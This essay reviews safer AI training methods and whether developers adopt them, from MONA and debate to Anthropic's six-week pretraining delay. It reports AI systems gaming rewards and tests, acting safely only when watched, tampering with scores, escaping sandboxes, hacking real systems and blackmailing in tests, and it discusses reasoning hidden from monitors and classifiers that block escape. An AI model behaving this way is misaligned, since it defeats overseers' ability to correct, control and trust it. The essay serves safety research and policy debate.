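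One proposal since then is to keep the search in a program that people can read, as Bengio and colleagues suggest for their Predictor. Carlsmith uses the term "open agency" for the general approach of building more transparent agents from opaque components. People could then see which plans the agent considered and why it chose one, even if they couldn't see how a network arrived at each forecast. The drawback, as with the Predictor, is that the agent would be slower.

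Language models have partly changed the problem. They can plan in words within a single network that developers train end to end, so Christiano's scheme could in principle cover their planning too. A monitor can also read the plan if the model writes it down.

Gaps between the stages of training also cause trouble. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, examined a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RL. Unlike other models, it showed negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering out examples with unwanted traits worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with ones from a different teacher model removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not.

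Those two traits therefore came largely from the teacher, and Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples passed them on. A developer who applied a safer form of RL to this model would start with faults from an earlier stage. The same effect could also be useful. Engels and Nanda note that once a teacher has a desired behaviour, perhaps through RL, it is easier to pass that behaviour on to later models.

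### A moving target

A safer counterpart to a risky training method can become obsolete when developers change methods. Christiano worked out his 2017 scheme for model-free RL, but over the next few years language models learned mainly by imitation. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes large-scale imitation of web text from 2019 to 2023, then training on more carefully chosen text, and then RL in purpose-built environments.

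RL on reasoning gave overseers a new way to check models, because the models wrote out long chains of thought that a monitor could read, but this may not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. A safer training method that avoids penalizing the reasoning, so that a monitor can read it, is less useful if the model never writes out the important reasoning.

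*Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at the November 2016 essay in which Christiano argued that developers might conceivably build AI with general human-level abilities without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He thought nobody would know how to align such a system, so researchers should first study how to align AI built with existing methods. The premise has held up fairly well, because much of the progress since then has come from larger networks, more data and more RL.

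Some safe alternatives also adapt to new training methods better than others. MONA only changes which rewards count towards an action, so developers can use it with many kinds of agent that learn from rewards. The idea behind it is older than today's language models. By contrast, synthetic documents about well-behaved AI only help with systems that learn from text.

Language models may give way to a much more powerful kind of AI. Byrnes (2026), a safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, argues in *My AGI safety research* that human intelligence depends on one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. In the 2025 edition, he argues that nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, and that superintelligence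 will follow.

If Byrnes is right that AGI will come from an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, much of the work on safer pretraining may not carry over. He doesn't expect routes other than pretraining to be safe by default, and he titled a July 2026 essay "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI". But his forecast is hard to act on, because nobody can test a safer counterpart to an algorithm before the algorithm exists.

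Some of the safer methods rely on training ending before people use the model. At that point, GRAFT deletes its removable parameters and inoculation prompting drops the instruction that permits cheating. Both methods would need a new design for agents that never stop learning. The RL pioneer Rich Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

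### Which traits does RL make more common?

Even when the training method stays the same, researchers can't reliably predict which traits it will strengthen, so they have to train a model to find out. This makes it expensive to develop a safer method, and hard to know whether it will work on the next model.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure, rather than guess at, the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, hope developers can use it to find the pressure behind a misaligned trait and remove that pressure, instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. They report testing the framework empirically across RL pipelines.

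A simple calculation, separate from Apollo's framework, shows how such a pressure works. Say that a share p of a model's attempts have some trait, and that those attempts earn d more reward on average than the others. A round of training with strength η then changes the share by roughly

Δp ≈ η · p · (1 − p) · d

Suppose a model thinks about what the grader wants in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts earn 0.2 more than the others. With η = 1, the share of such attempts is only about 2.5% after five rounds, but it reaches half after about 25 rounds and 99% after about 46. A developer who looked for the trait early on might dismiss it as rare.

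RL can strengthen a trait even when the trait isn't the reason for the extra reward. If the attempts in which an agent flatters the host also happen to have the most careful budgets, RL will strengthen the flattery along with the budgeting, even if the host dislikes being flattered. Penalising flattery may help. The developer could also look for careful attempts without flattery and train on more of those.

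*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when RL favours reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, such reasoning can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. A plausible explanation is that a habit such as writing long plans earns reward on only some tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. This would make safe training less competitive, because developers want varied training to make models more capable.

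The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI devised a test for reward-seeking that uses versions of a model from different points in RL. Researchers use synthetic documents to teach each version the preferences of its grader and of some other authority, such as its users or the law, then see whose preferences it adopts. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect that Apollo and OpenAI had reported.

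Other experiments show why capability scores are a poor guide to which behaviors RL has selected. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with deliberate loopholes. Models learned to act safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to change a score they had access to. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also survived further training or became harder to remove.

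IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that such behaviour became more frequent as models became more capable. AISI found no clear trend when it compared finished models from different developers, but those models also differ in how much alignment training they have had. The two findings are compatible if greater capability makes models more likely to cheat and alignment training often counteracts this.

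### Does safety have to cost ability?

There is a good deal of evidence that safety doesn't have to reduce capability, at least for current models. Debate, MONA, the GRAFT method of Ward and colleagues, and OpenAI's RL on conversations that reward good behaviour each reduced misbehaviour without lowering ability in at least one comparison.

An outside group has partly reproduced OpenAI's safety results. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved on subjects outside its training and on general alignment tests, and became harder to corrupt with prompts asking it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room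 for improvement. If so, this kind of training may help less as models get better, unless the data improves too.

In the favourable comparisons involving debate, MONA and GRAFT, the original method also had a reward that training could exploit. A safer method could therefore do better because less of its training went into exploiting the reward. When Kenton and colleagues gave ordinary RL the correct answers, it outperformed debate. Safety and capability are therefore easiest to combine when the reward is poor, and a developer with a very good reward has less to gain from switching.

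The 2024 report *Misalignment and Catastrophe* is much more pessimistic. It concludes that without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes. It argues that the most important tasks, including alignment research, require achieving outcomes despite new and varied obstacles. It also argues that stopping others from deploying misaligned AI seems to require powerful aligned AI. On this view, a safe but limited system is unlikely to be enough. But a system that can overcome unforeseen obstacles must be able to find methods nobody has checked, and that ability would also help it get past its developers' safeguards.

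This argument is strongest against methods that make a system safe by restricting what it can do. It is weaker against methods that aim to change what the system tries to do, because a system that can get around a safeguard may have no reason to. These methods still face Carlsmith's problem of whether training can reliably instil the right aims, which experiments on today's models can't settle for much more capable systems.

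Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and was later chief scientist at AISI, takes a position between the two. In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Tom Reed, he said that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Researchers have measured most of the gains from safer training on tasks where they could still check the answers themselves, so the gains are weak evidence about what happens after that shift.

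## Do developers use the safer methods?

Developers already use some of the safer methods, mostly those that fit easily into their existing training. The more ambitious schemes, such as debate and MONA, appear mainly in experiments. The companies' own accounts suggest roughly this picture:

| Safer method | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents about good AI behaviour | Anthropic uses them to train Claude |
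| RL that leaves the model's reasoning free of penalties | OpenAI researchers recommend it, and Anthropic tries to follow it |
| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic probably uses it |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Alibaba used it for the smaller Qwen3 models |
| RL on conversations that reward good behaviour | OpenAI has tested it |
| Debate and MONA | Google DeepMind has tested both |
| Rewards for each step of reasoning | DeepSeek tried them and gave them up |
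| Training on dilemmas that resemble the safety tests | Anthropic used it for two models only |

### What the companies say about their training

According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic aligns Claude in three ways. It trains the model on synthetic documents that reflect Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. It fine-tunes the model on good answers to difficult questions. It also trains the model in a varied set of RL environments, which are practice tasks paired with programs that score the model's attempts.

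In one of Anthropic's experiments, training on documents and stories about admirable AI cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. The documents resemble those that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining. Anthropic also found that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues had not tested.

Anthropic chose its fine-tuning examples by trial and error. Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test, but the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried quite different examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. For example, a host might ask whether to tell parents that the kitchen failed an inspection the day before a children's party.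 With 3 million tokens, these examples worked about as well as the test-like ones had with 85 million.

Anthropic trained only two released models on the test-like examples, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

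The evidence on inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt gives the model permission to cheat, is less direct. Anthropic tested it on coding tasks from the training of its real models, and Claude's constitution contains text related to it. This suggests that Anthropic uses the method but doesn't show how widely. Anthropic says it wants the method because improving oversight until it stops rewarding bad behaviour can be difficult or expensive.

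In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, so they concentrated on methods that are easy to add to current training. They acknowledged that some methods could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubted these would be ready in time. Their plan is to use AI to help people judge a model's behaviour, to train the model on those judgements, and to work out which situations the training has to cover. Monitoring and access limits provide a second defence if the model turns out misaligned anyway.

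Several researchers who worked on MONA and debate helped write the plan, but it describes an approach and doesn't record how any Gemini model was trained. Its goal is also more modest than Christiano's, because it covers only systems that developers might plausibly build over the next few increases in scale, rather than arbitrarily capable ones.

OpenAI saw no loss of ability when it tested RL that rewards good behaviour in conversations, so the method looks like a good candidate for production. OpenAI is also studying why models behave well, using the reward-seeking test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's examples is an agent that was trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of every level but learned to run to the right instead.

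Cost strongly influenced the Chinese developers' choices. It was one of DeepSeek's reasons for giving up step rewards, and the savings from distillation were enough reason for Alibaba to use it, regardless of its effect on safety.

### When a training run goes wrong

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during RL, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The model had learned to do this on tasks that did. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before these behaviors began, and changed the environments before continuing.

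By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings as false alarms.

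To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computer systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents. The experiment makes that plausible, but it used a higher concentration of bad environments than the ordinary training mix, so it is weak evidence of what that mix would have done without the repairs.

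OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training after the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It also added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside tests. It then added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, and adjusted it so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading the classifier.

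In a later analysis, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic did find that biased reasoning had become less common in newer models, which it tentatively attributes to better environments for RL and alignment training.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained on Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, after at least one earlier incident of the same kind. Anthropic partly agreed with the criticism in its April 2026 risk report. It judged that its errors posed no significant safety risk with a model of this ability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Not training on a model's reasoning is among the simplest safer methods, and Anthropic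 failed to follow it despite trying.

### What makes a developer switch

Ease of use seems to matter a great deal in whether developers adopt a method. They can add documents, examples and prompt changes to their existing pipeline as data, and remove them if they don't help. By contrast, MONA requires judging every step, and Scientist AI requires a new kind of system.

A safer method that makes a model less capable can lose customers, who can easily switch to another model, as Leike noted. A safer method that also improves the product is much easier to adopt. Customers don't want a coding assistant that fakes a passing test, so a developer has a commercial reason to prevent this even if it cares nothing about alignment. Repairing broken RL environments probably makes models more capable as well as safer. The incentive is weaker for faults that customers don't see, such as a model that behaves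 well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

Competition complicates the decision to use safer methods. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might all prefer a slower race but risk falling behind if they slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which attributes this problem to intense competitive pressure on companies and countries. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development.

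Suppose a company switches to a safer method while its rival keeps the risky one. The company loses 5% of its customers and attracts another 2% who want a more reliable model, so it ends up with fewer customers. Research can reduce the 5% loss, and a reputation for safety can increase the 2% gain. An enforceable agreement can remove most of the loss by making the rival switch too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is relying partly on reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he describes trying to get companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he does this in recruiting. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

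Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. He mainly objects that Anthropic's own standard is still far too low, so getting others to match it achieves too little. Being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, but Amodei concedes that it also speeds up the whole field.

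### Paying with time

A developer can accept the alignment tax even if it can't reduce it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference to areas such as alignment. In the spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features.

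Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, because other research and development continues in the meantime. This is probably a slight underestimate.

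Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

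Some critics consider these measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when the only safe course is to stop. In an earlier response to Amodei's September essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used the time for later training anyway.

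Defenders reply that stopping alone could make things worse. Another commenter on that post imagines that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. On those numbers, Anthropic should press for everyone to slow down but shouldn't drop out by itself. Amodei similarly rejects a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A third commenter thought a fake delay was unlikely because someone inside the company would probably expose it after such a public statement. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown under an international agreement but still considers the announcement a step in the right direction.

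The 2–3 days measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safer the next model will be. Six weeks of work on alignment and security could be worth more than the delay alone, particularly if the resulting methods make later models easier to align. But if the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, it is also a smaller sacrifice than Amodei implies. Investors did not punish the company for it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although the company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks and the rise may have had other causes.
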